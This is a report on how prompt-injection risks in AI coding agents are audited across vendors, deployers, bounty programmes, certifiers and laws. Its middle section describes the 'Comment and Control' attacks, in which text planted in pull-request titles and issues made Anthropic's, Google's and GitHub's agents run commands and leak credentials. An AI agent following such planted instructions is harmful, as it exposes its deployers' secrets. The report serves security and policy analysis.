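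NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the post, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). The NCCoE received about 650 responses to its first paper on the subject, and more respondents favoured adapting existing identity standards than replacing them.

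The NCCoE plans a practice guide with example designs tested on commercial products. The work is still open for comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). For now, the deploying organisation can use the tenets to find gaps in its own set-up, but it would be unreasonable to fail a deployer for missing a tenet that no available product meets.

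National cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also issued joint guidance, TechInformed reports. Its five risk areas are privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies warn that one compromise can do much more damage when an agent has too many privileges, and that opaque systems are harder to audit. Opacity is a difficulty for the deployer view, since the models a deployer would have to audit are among the most opaque parts of the system.

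In one of the agencies' scenarios, a system checks permissions only once, at startup. An attacker can then exploit permissions that are out of date, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from Permit.io, which sells access-control software. The post concludes that companies need continuous checks, which suits its publisher but follows fairly directly from the scenario. It also acknowledges that if the service that checks permissions fails, the company must either stop the agent's work or let it continue unchecked. The US practices for AI incidents from October 2026 can also apply to deployers, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that their definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection.

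### Contracts and legal duties

Deployers have a strong financial reason to audit, because their contracts often leave them with the losses. *Agentic AI* (February 2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, argues that the supplier largely controls whether an agent stays within the permissions its customer has set, while many contracts make the customer responsible for legal compliance. The customer therefore faces the regulator when the agent breaks the law.

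Suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. They often exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, the kinds of loss an agent is likely to cause. The contract may also cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid. If D pays $20,000 a year and a leak costs it $2 million, D would recover at most 1% of the loss under a cap of one year's fees, and might recover nothing because of the exclusions.

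Indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, are usually little help. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* describes them as heavily qualified and focused on specific issues such as intellectual property, rather than on data theft or security breaches caused by an agent. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, warns that AI suppliers often cap liability at a fraction of the fees and may give the customer little or no right to understand how the system reaches its decisions. These firms earn money by negotiating contracts, and Clifford Chance gives no count of how many contracts contain each term. Still, their descriptions agree closely enough that the deploying organisation should expect such terms in its own contracts.

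Older contracts also assume that software produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* points out that the person may learn of an agent's action only afterwards. Clifford Chance lists rights that a customer may then lack, including access to logs, the power to suspend the agent in real time and the supplier's help with an investigation. D would need all three to audit the agent properly. Large customers may be able to negotiate for them, but the firm concedes that this may be impossible with off-the-shelf products.

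This weakens the argument from financial incentives. Heavy losses give D a reason to look for flaws, but they don't give it access to A's model or harness. A low cap also gives A less reason to look. It makes sense for D to bear the loss when it gives the agent a secret the agent doesn't need, but much less sense when the harness exposes a secret that D had to supply.

The EU AI Act gives deployers some duties of their own, mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Once those rules apply, Article 26 will require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems resistant to attack, but a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies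 a high-risk system or puts an ordinary one to a high-risk use.

An agent that reviews code would normally not count as high-risk, so these duties would rarely apply to D. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may matter more. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures suited to the risk and, where appropriate, to test those measures regularly. If D's bug tracker contains customers' names and complaints, D would have trouble justifying its use of an agent it had never tested. But the article doesn't mention prompt injection or specify what such a test should cover.

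The United Kingdom has no overarching legal framework for AI liability, according to *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm* (Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, was consulting on a draft statement about AI liability.

### What deployers cannot do

Even with a good contract, D would be testing A's model from outside. D could count how often an attack succeeds, but it couldn't tell whether a slightly reworded version would get past the model's defences.

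Suppliers can also change their products without telling D. C may change its remote server, and a vendor may update a hosted model without changing its name. D can repeat the audit only after updates it knows about. It could run a small set of tests every day to catch some of the others, though these would detect only changes that affect what they test.

Staff are probably the most serious constraint. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* cites an Omdia survey of 400 security leaders, who were involved in 22 agent projects on average, and in 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. These smaller companies had nearly three quarters of the average number of projects, usually with far fewer security staff. If we assume that one person needs two weeks to audit each project, 16 projects would take 32 weeks, and by then many of the agents would have changed. Companies without a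 security leader, which the survey wouldn't have reached, are probably worse off.

Many organisations have made little progress on AI oversight. Help Net Security cites McKinsey figures that put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%. These figures cover AI in general, and "governance" can mean many things, but the gap is so wide that most deployers probably don't carry out anything like the audit described above.

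A small company can reduce the auditing work by giving its agent less to do. An agent that has no access to secrets and cannot change anything needs much less testing. Clifford Chance recommends limiting an agent's authority when the contract offers little protection. This option is less attractive to a company that bought the agent to save labour.

Deployer audits also duplicate a lot of work. If a thousand companies connect A's agent to B's platform and C's server, each would have to pay to test the same connections, and most would find or miss the same weaknesses.

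## The case for independent researchers and disclosure programmes

An independent researcher can test those connections once and publish the result for all thousand companies. The researcher can also start with one weakness and look for it in every product that might share it. Vendors and deployers don't have much reason to do this, and a vendor usually starts with its own product and looks for weaknesses there.

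Vendors sometimes test each other's products. Microsoft found the flaw in Anthropic's harness, and Anthropic included an OpenAI model in its comparison. But a company gains from bad results about a competitor, so readers have reason to discount those results. Independent researchers also have interests, such as reputation, bounties and often an employer that sells security services, but they rarely have an agent of their own to protect.

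Research on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs, shows how much outsiders can cover. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 1,033 ready-made components that add AI to these jobs. They recorded where text enters the model's prompt, what comes out, what the agent can do and how the component controls access. They then built a tool that traces whether untrusted text in a job can reach something sensitive, and ran it on 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories. The tool flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the team confirmed that 496 of them were exploitable by the kind of attacker it had assumed.

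The tool looked for two patterns. In the first, an outsider's text reaches the agent's prompt. In the second, that text influences the agent's output, which a later script in the same job uses. Deployer D might have written such a script to label pull requests based on the agent's review, and vendor A's injection tests would not cover it. About 96% of the tool's warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't account for vulnerabilities the tool missed.

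Other researchers attack running agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that *GitInject* (2026) reproduced eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows across four AI providers. It also measured how people use hidden text addressed to AI systems on GitHub, and found that the main use was directing their own agents. Vendor B could use that result, because a filter that treated all hidden instructions as attacks would break many legitimate set-ups.

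Outsiders also examine parts that would otherwise get little attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 "skills" (add-ons for agents) on the ClawHub marketplace. More than a third had at least one security flaw, and 13.4% had critical ones. Many people who write such add-ons are in developer C's position, and few of them would pay for an audit.

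### "Comment and Control"

The clearest example of cross-vendor research began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code for vulnerabilities inside a GitHub job. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported a flaw in the tool in October 2025. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the tool copied each pull request's title straight into the model's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that made the agent run commands and post the results in its review.

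Lyons (2026) reports in the Register article *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data. Guan showed that it could expose the job's credentials, including the key used to pay for calls to Anthropic's model.

Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, then tried the same approach on other agents. It worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps maintainers handle issues (problem reports and requests filed on a repository). The agent posted its own Gemini key in a public comment.

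The approach also worked on GitHub's Copilot agent, where Guan got past three extra defences. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and restricted its network connections. The attack required someone on the victim's project to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, but the planted instructions did not appear on the page that this person would read.

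The name "Comment and Control" is a pun on "command and control", the systems criminals use to direct computers they have taken over. Guan's attacks did not need such systems because the instructions and the stolen data both travelled through GitHub.

The danger was smaller for repositories that kept GitHub's default settings, which withhold secrets from jobs run on pull requests from forks. Forks are copies of a repository in which outsiders normally prepare their changes. Guan noted that some repositories give such jobs access to secrets, but did not say how many.

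All three companies confirmed the findings but responded differently. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4, and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. It blocked one command the attack had used and told customers to review only pull requests they trust. It also recommended that a maintainer approve jobs started by outside contributors. This advice is sensible, but it limits the tool's use on public projects, where code from strangers needs review most.

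Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the company had added protective instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. He also said the attack on Anthropic's product should still work in principle with a different payload, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

GitHub first closed the report, calling the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

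When Guan published his account on 15 April 2026, none of the companies had issued an advisory or a CVE. He told Lyons he knew that some users were still running a vulnerable version and might never find out. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions.

Guan could compare all three products, and he concluded that the common cause was their design, which put strangers' text, powerful tools and secrets in the same environment. Someone who saw only the report to Anthropic might have blamed a carelessly assembled prompt, and someone who saw only the report to GitHub might have blamed an incomplete filter. Guan's comparison is probably the best argument for cross-vendor research, because it points to a design change that all three companies could make.

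Guan called his work the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major agents. Whether it was the first depends on how narrowly one defines the pattern, and others had already run similar campaigns. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of findings about several vendors' agents in August 2025. In December 2025 the security company Aikido described prompt injection in GitHub jobs that use AI agents, under the name PromptPwnd. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reported bypassing human approval in three agent platforms and running commands of its choice.

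### From report to publication

Guan had to report essentially the same weakness three times. Anthropic and GitHub took his reports through HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for other organisations, while Google used its own programme. No recipient was responsible for all three reports.

A report on a platform such as HackerOne must first be in scope, meaning that the programme accepts reports about that product and that type of flaw. Triage staff then check whether the flaw is real, new and serious enough to act on. They may close the report as a duplicate, out of scope, spam or "informative", meaning useful but not in need of immediate action. If they accept it, the company rates the flaw's severity, decides on a payment and works on a fix. The researcher usually needs the company's agreement before publishing.

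Disclosure programmes depend heavily on triage. GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative, and a researcher with less time or less skill at reading code might have given up. The record would then have shown a closed report and no vulnerability.

Payments also don't always match a flaw's severity. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it considered critical, while GitHub paid $500 for one that, according to Guan, it had initially said posed no significant security risk. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who also tested three vendors' agents, argued in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) that paying for each bypass separately can make an unsolved design problem look solved.

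Disclosure programmes also set rules on publication. In its policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The company also supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to coordinate the timing.

OpenAI had a similar rule in July 2024. Researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report. If authorisation was late, a researcher would have had to keep waiting or break the rules. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's newer AI safety programme follows the same rules as its security programme, with some additions. In a separate policy, OpenAI promises to list confirmed public CVEs and to credit researchers who ask for it,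 but this gives researchers no right to publish on their own.

Disclosure is harder to time when several products share a weakness. If Guan had published in November 2025, when Anthropic paid him, he would have warned Anthropic's customers months earlier. But he would also have shown attackers what to try on GitHub's agent before GitHub settled his report in March. The slowest vendor can therefore delay the warning to everyone else's customers, even if each vendor's timetable is reasonable.

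### Safe harbour and the six-part example

Researchers also need legal permission, because breaking into a computer can be a crime even when the intruder means well. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith within stated limits. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who studies a model's unintended behaviour may not be looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

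HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap on 20 January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research.

In its accompanying guidance, HackerOne says a company should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary software is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves.

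The new safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It also does not change the scope of any disclosure programme, so a company can adopt it without inviting tests of more products.

Suppose vendor A has adopted the safe harbour, and a researcher wants to know whether a ticket in C's bug tracker can make the code reviewer leak D's secrets. A's promise covers the model and the harness, but the attack also has to pass through C's server and B's runner to reach the secrets D stored there. A has agreed to help if somebody else makes a claim against the researcher, but presumably only over research that A had the right to authorise, which does not include an attack on C's server.

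The six parts form 15 possible pairs, and in 13 of them the two parts have different owners. Some of these pairs never exchange data directly, so fewer connections are worth testing. A safe harbour from A fully covers only one pair, the model and the harness, and one from B fully covers only the platform and the runner. C and D own one part each, so neither can on its own authorise a test of any pair.

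If all four owners adopted the safe harbour, the researcher would have a promise for every part. Each programme would still need to include the relevant part in its scope, and the researcher would have to follow four sets of rules on testing and publication. Coverage is probably weakest at D, since many companies that use agents have no disclosure programme.

A researcher who acts as the deployer does not need D's permission. The researcher creates a repository, installs A's agent, adds fake secrets and attacks the set-up from a second account. Guan published a demonstration repository for his attack on Anthropic's product. If C's server is open source, the researcher can run a copy and may not need C's permission either. That leaves A and B, both large companies that are likely to have disclosure programmes.

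This approach works well for flaws in default settings, which affect many customers at once. It is much less useful for finding what deployers have changed. A researcher's copy of the code reviewer would not show that D lets strangers file tickets, or that somebody at D gave the agent a token that can alter code. If C runs its server remotely, the researcher must also get C's permission or leave that connection untested.

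### What the programmes pay for

Researchers usually read a programme's scope before deciding where to spend their time. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause harm without counting as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

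The programmes differ a good deal in what they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared several of them in July 2025, and the Anthropic and Google rows in the table draw on it. A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

| Company | What it pays for | Limits | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
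| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, data theft, other harmful actions by agents | Hijacks must work at least half the time; no jailbreaks | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, up to $25,000 | Researchers have to apply | July 2025 |
| Google | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation or theft of models | No jailbreaks | July 2025 |
| GitHub (Microsoft) | Paid for Guan's injection report | Had first closed it as a known issue | March 2026 |

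The table leaves out some of what these companies accept. For example, Anthropic's jailbreak programme did not cover Guan's finding, but the company paid for it through its HackerOne programme. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $100 for a critical flaw that exposed customers' keys, so a researcher who wanted to earn money from Anthropic would have had good reason to work on jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google excluded jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for some of them.

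OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least half the time saves triage staff from spending days trying to reproduce something that happened once. But it also excludes attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. If an injection works one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who opens ten pull requests has about a 65% chance of at least one success.

The rule also doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make. If an attack has a 50% success rate, ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes about 38% of the time, so a researcher could fail to show that a qualifying attack meets the threshold. OpenAI could fix this by specifying a number of attempts, and could accept less reliable attacks when the harm is severe.

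OpenAI also requires anyone who tests risks from MCP to comply with the terms of service of any third parties. It can hardly require less, since it has no authority over other companies' servers. But if A had the same rule and C's terms prohibited security testing, a researcher who attacked the agent through C's server would break A's rules as well as C's. By using standard terms, C could unintentionally keep researchers from testing the connection between the agent and its server.

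### The flood of reports

Disclosure programmes depend on people to review the reports, and AI has made reports much easier to produce. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a wave of inaccurate and invented submissions that has forced some companies to suspend their programmes. At curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%, so maintainers now have to examine more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

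The larger platforms have seen a milder decline in the share of reports that are valid. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that since January 2025 submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown to 2.8 times their earlier level and valid reports to 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third, but companies are still learning about far more real flaws. Sprague said she could not reliably separate the reports written by AI from the rest, and that many good reports now involve AI.

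HackerOne (2026) gives a more positive picture of AI security research, with valid reports of AI vulnerabilities up 222% in two years. The edition draws on 92,194 valid reports of all kinds, with platform data from July 2025 to June 2026. Its public summary does not give the number that concerned AI, so the rise could mean hundreds of additional reports or thousands.

Part of the increase comes from companies inviting more tests. Sprague said the number of programmes covering AI doubled over the same two years, so valid AI reports per programme rose by about 60%. Some of the fastest growth was also in categories that have little to do with attacks across several parts of an agent. Reports of leaked system prompts, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, rose by 557%, and reports of misinformation by 455%.

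The figures are hard to reconcile with last year's. In its 2025 edition, HackerOne reported a 210% rise in valid AI reports and 1,121 programmes with AI in scope, an increase of 270% in one year. If the number of programmes grew that much in one year but only doubled over two, it must have fallen by nearly half in the second, so a change in definitions seems more likely. HackerOne also sells bounty programmes and AI testing, and its summary advertises a product next to each problem it describes. The figures are good evidence that researchers are finding more AI flaws, but they don't reliably show how fast the number is growing.

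Finding more flaws does not guarantee that more get fixed. According to HackerOne, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 between 2024 and 2026, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. The average can fall while open reports accumulate because it counts only resolved reports. About 70% of the 111 security leaders in HackerOne's survey said that confirmed flaws reached them faster than their teams could fix them. These leaders worked at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and smaller deployers probably have a harder time.

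Companies have reacted differently. In one week, Microsoft announced a record $20 million in payments, Apple limited how many reports a researcher may file, and Google changed its prices, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. Microsoft's payments went to 562 researchers, while a year earlier 344 researchers shared about $17 million, so the average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000.

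Sprague described private programmes for trusted participants and limits based on a researcher's record. Both reduce noise but could keep out newcomers. A university team with one unusual finding in five vendors' agents would have no record with any of those vendors.

### What researchers choose to test

Curious researchers find attacks that nobody had thought to measure. In August 2026, Rehberger described a way to exploit Claude Code without the model following malicious instructions from the website it visited. A reader pointed out to Willison (2026) that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the danger came from the agent's working environment. An injection benchmark would probably have missed it, as would an auditor who tested only a standard list of threats.

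Curiosity and rewards draw people to the same well-known products. Guan told Lyons that he considered Microsoft, Google and Anthropic the top three, and that other vendors' agents might have the same weakness. In HackerOne's survey of 408 researchers, 68% said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. That may encourage them to look for complex attacks that run through several parts of an agent, but it doesn't help C, whose small bug-tracker server offers researchers no money or fame.

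The gaps are probably largest where companies offer no reward. The Future of Life Institute found no bounty for model vulnerabilities at DeepSeek in July 2025, although many companies use its models. Bounties also don't usually pay for negative results. A researcher who spends a week on C's server and finds nothing has little reason to write it up, so a deployer who sees no published flaws can't tell whether the server is secure or nobody has looked.

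Vendors can direct some outside researchers to neglected areas. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of testers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop, but OpenAI decides what they examine. For the code reviewer, somebody would have to give researchers a list of the connections between all six parts and get permission from all four owners. The researchers would also need to be paid for their time even if they found nothing, and would have to record every test they ran.

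## The case for outside auditors and public authorities

An outside auditor could do all of this under an ordinary contract. If all four owners authorized it, the auditor would file a ticket in C's bug tracker as a stranger might, watch the text reach A's model, and check whether any of D's secrets left through B's platform. It could then repeat the test with a competing agent and publish both results, and it would have no product of its own in the comparison. If C refused, a public authority with the right powers could order C to open its server to inspection.

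Nobody seems to audit the attack surfaces of AI agents across vendors yet. The organisations that come closest mostly examine single products for their vendors, or check frontier models for dangers much larger than a leaked key.

### Certification of agents

One private scheme, AIUC-1, certifies agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The controls cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. SOC 2, a long-established type of audit report for service companies, covers general security controls but not those risks.

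AIUC first helps the client close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, according to the audit firm Schellman. It then attacks the agent in production, for example with prompt injections and attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. An accredited audit firm, such as Schellman or Sensiba, reviews the evidence, which consists of production code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). AIUC issues the certificate. It repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

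AIUC-1 certification is much closer to an audit than a vendor's system card is, because somebody other than the vendor runs the attacks and an auditor reads the code as well as the results. It also involves testing particular agents, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI.

But the vendor still decides what to certify. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses the agent, its tools, its data flows and where it runs. Vendor A could have its reviewer certified with no outside tool server connected, then show the certificate to D, which uses the reviewer with C's server. The certificate would be accurate but wouldn't cover the connection to C's server.

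A certificate for a platform leaves even more untested. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the voice company ElevenLabs earned certification after more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. Its platform runs over three million voice agents for other businesses. Even if every simulation had used a different agent, AIUC would have tested only about one in 600 agents. The simulations presumably tested what the agents have in common, which is useful, but each business adds its own instructions and connections.

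AIUC overstated the results when it announced that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product. Suppose AIUC divided 5,000 simulations evenly among the six areas, leaving about 830 for security, and no attack in those 830 succeeded. If the true success rate were 0.36%, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within 200 calls.

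Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about a dozen versions between tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Some vendors of coding agents have started to use the scheme. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026), a record of changes to Cursor's published terms, shows that the company added AIUC-1 to its list of certifications on 27 August. Cursor offers the certificates and reports on request, so a prospective customer can read them. To compare several vendors, the customer would have to request a report from each and check whether the auditors examined similar set-ups.

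The harder problem is AIUC's independence. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that obtain them. It also helps clients prepare for the tests. Schellman stresses that it acts as an assessor and never as a consultant, but AIUC does both. The vendor also chooses and pays the audit firm, so a firm known for being strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

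Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses. In the ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC said "leading insurers" offered the policy, so other companies probably carry at least part of the risk. An insurer also cares mainly about the losses its policy covers, which may not include a leak of a customer's keys.

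AIUC has some links to the companies it might certify. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post from an AI security vendor, AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in its $15 million first round. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, also lists Google Cloud and Cisco as contributors. These links don't show favouritism, and an auditor needs people who know how agents work. But anyone reading an AIUC report on an Anthropic agent should know about the investment.

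Accountants may supply some of the missing independence. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body that governs SOC 2, became AIUC's partner in October. Until then the scheme had rested largely on AIUC's own authority. But the partnership doesn't seem to have changed AIUC's role. Sensiba's announcement in November still describes AIUC as the body that accredits auditors and runs the technical tests. AIUC sensibly watched Sensiba carry out a trial audit of Cresta, a customer-service platform, before granting Sensiba full accreditation, but nobody outside the scheme performs a similar check on AIUC.

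### Public institutes and embedded evaluators

Government institutes don't depend on fees from the vendors they test. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Both mainly test frontier models, and developers give them access by agreement.

Public authorities have the skill to test agents. In January 2025 the US institute, working with its British counterpart, reported testing an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack for the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, and the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the result is another example of adaptive attacks succeeding more often than those in a fixed test.

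An institute can also compare vendors by the same criteria and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Vendors rarely produce such comparisons of their own products. But governments have interests too, and a US agency isn't an entirely disinterested judge of American and Chinese models. A buyer in a third country might reasonably want a second institute to repeat the test.

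According to ExecutiveGov, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it withholds from their developers, so that companies can't train on the questions as they can with public benchmarks. The same approach would suit prompt injection, because a vendor can train its model to resist any published collection of attacks. These tests still wouldn't cover D's permissions or C's server.

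In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could solve part of the access problem, because they could start with the code, which Microsoft's researchers needed in order to find the flaw in Anthropic's harness.

However, an evaluator at vendor A would have no right to examine B's platform or C's server, and its usefulness to D would depend on what A let it publish. If the same evaluators worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, they might notice a weakness that both harnesses share, but they could warn other vendors only if their confidentiality agreements allowed it. Both companies could also withdraw their pledges, which is a good reason to require such access by law.

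### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to write outside audits into law, though mainly to prevent catastrophes. The table lists the main instruments and the extent to which each would cover the code reviewer.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it addresses | Does it reach the code reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with yearly audits from 2028 | Very large developers of frontier models | Only the model, and only for catastrophic risks |
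| California SB 813, as introduced | Proposed voluntary certification | Developers of models and applications | It could, if a vendor sought a certificate |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Proposed rules for auditors | People and firms that audit AI | Only if another law required the audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six AI companies | Only through the companies' general controls |
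| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that provide such models | The model, and sometimes an agent by the same company |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Possibly, but control incidents exclude prompt injection |

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require annual third-party audits of AI developers' safety practices. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of models pass that computing threshold now, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 will by 2027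 and more than 200 by 2030.

The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, is stronger on independence than anything in AIUC-1. It bars an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

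The auditor then reports on the developer's compliance, internal controls and any major departures from its duties. It must also describe its methods and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may matter more than the penalty.

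The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework for catastrophic risk and follows it. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A leak that cost D $2 million would be 1/500 of that amount, so Vendor A could pass its audit even if its code reviewer leaked customers' keys to outsiders.

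A cyberattack by a hijacked agent could qualify under the act if the agent acted without meaningful human oversight and caused damage on that scale. But the act excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, so in an attack through several parts, A could argue that D's permissions or C's server caused most of the damage. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that the duties don't fall on ordinary business users, but predicts effects on vendor contracts. D will at least be able to read A's published audit.

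OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but other parts of the industry opposed the audits. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, quotes an objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses auditors' skill, but not how two competent auditors would reach the same verdict. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few of either exist for frontier AI.

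TechNet's objection doesn't justify going back to self-reporting. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work, and compares this to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Early auditors will probably disagree about some things, but later standards could build on their published methods.

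Two California bills from 2025 addressed outside review of AI. SB 813, as introduced, proposed to let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The scheme could cover agent products that the Illinois act misses, but vendors would benefit more from a lenient certifier, and a customer like D could find it harder to recover its losses. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and rules on their independence. It would have addressed part of TechNet's complaint without requiring any vendor to be audited.

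The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls and use outside auditors. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not sign, so when an Anthropic agent runs on GitHub, the accord covers the agent's developer but not the platform's owner. The accord would probably not replace an Illinois audit either, because Illinois lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law or guidance document only if it requires independent audits.

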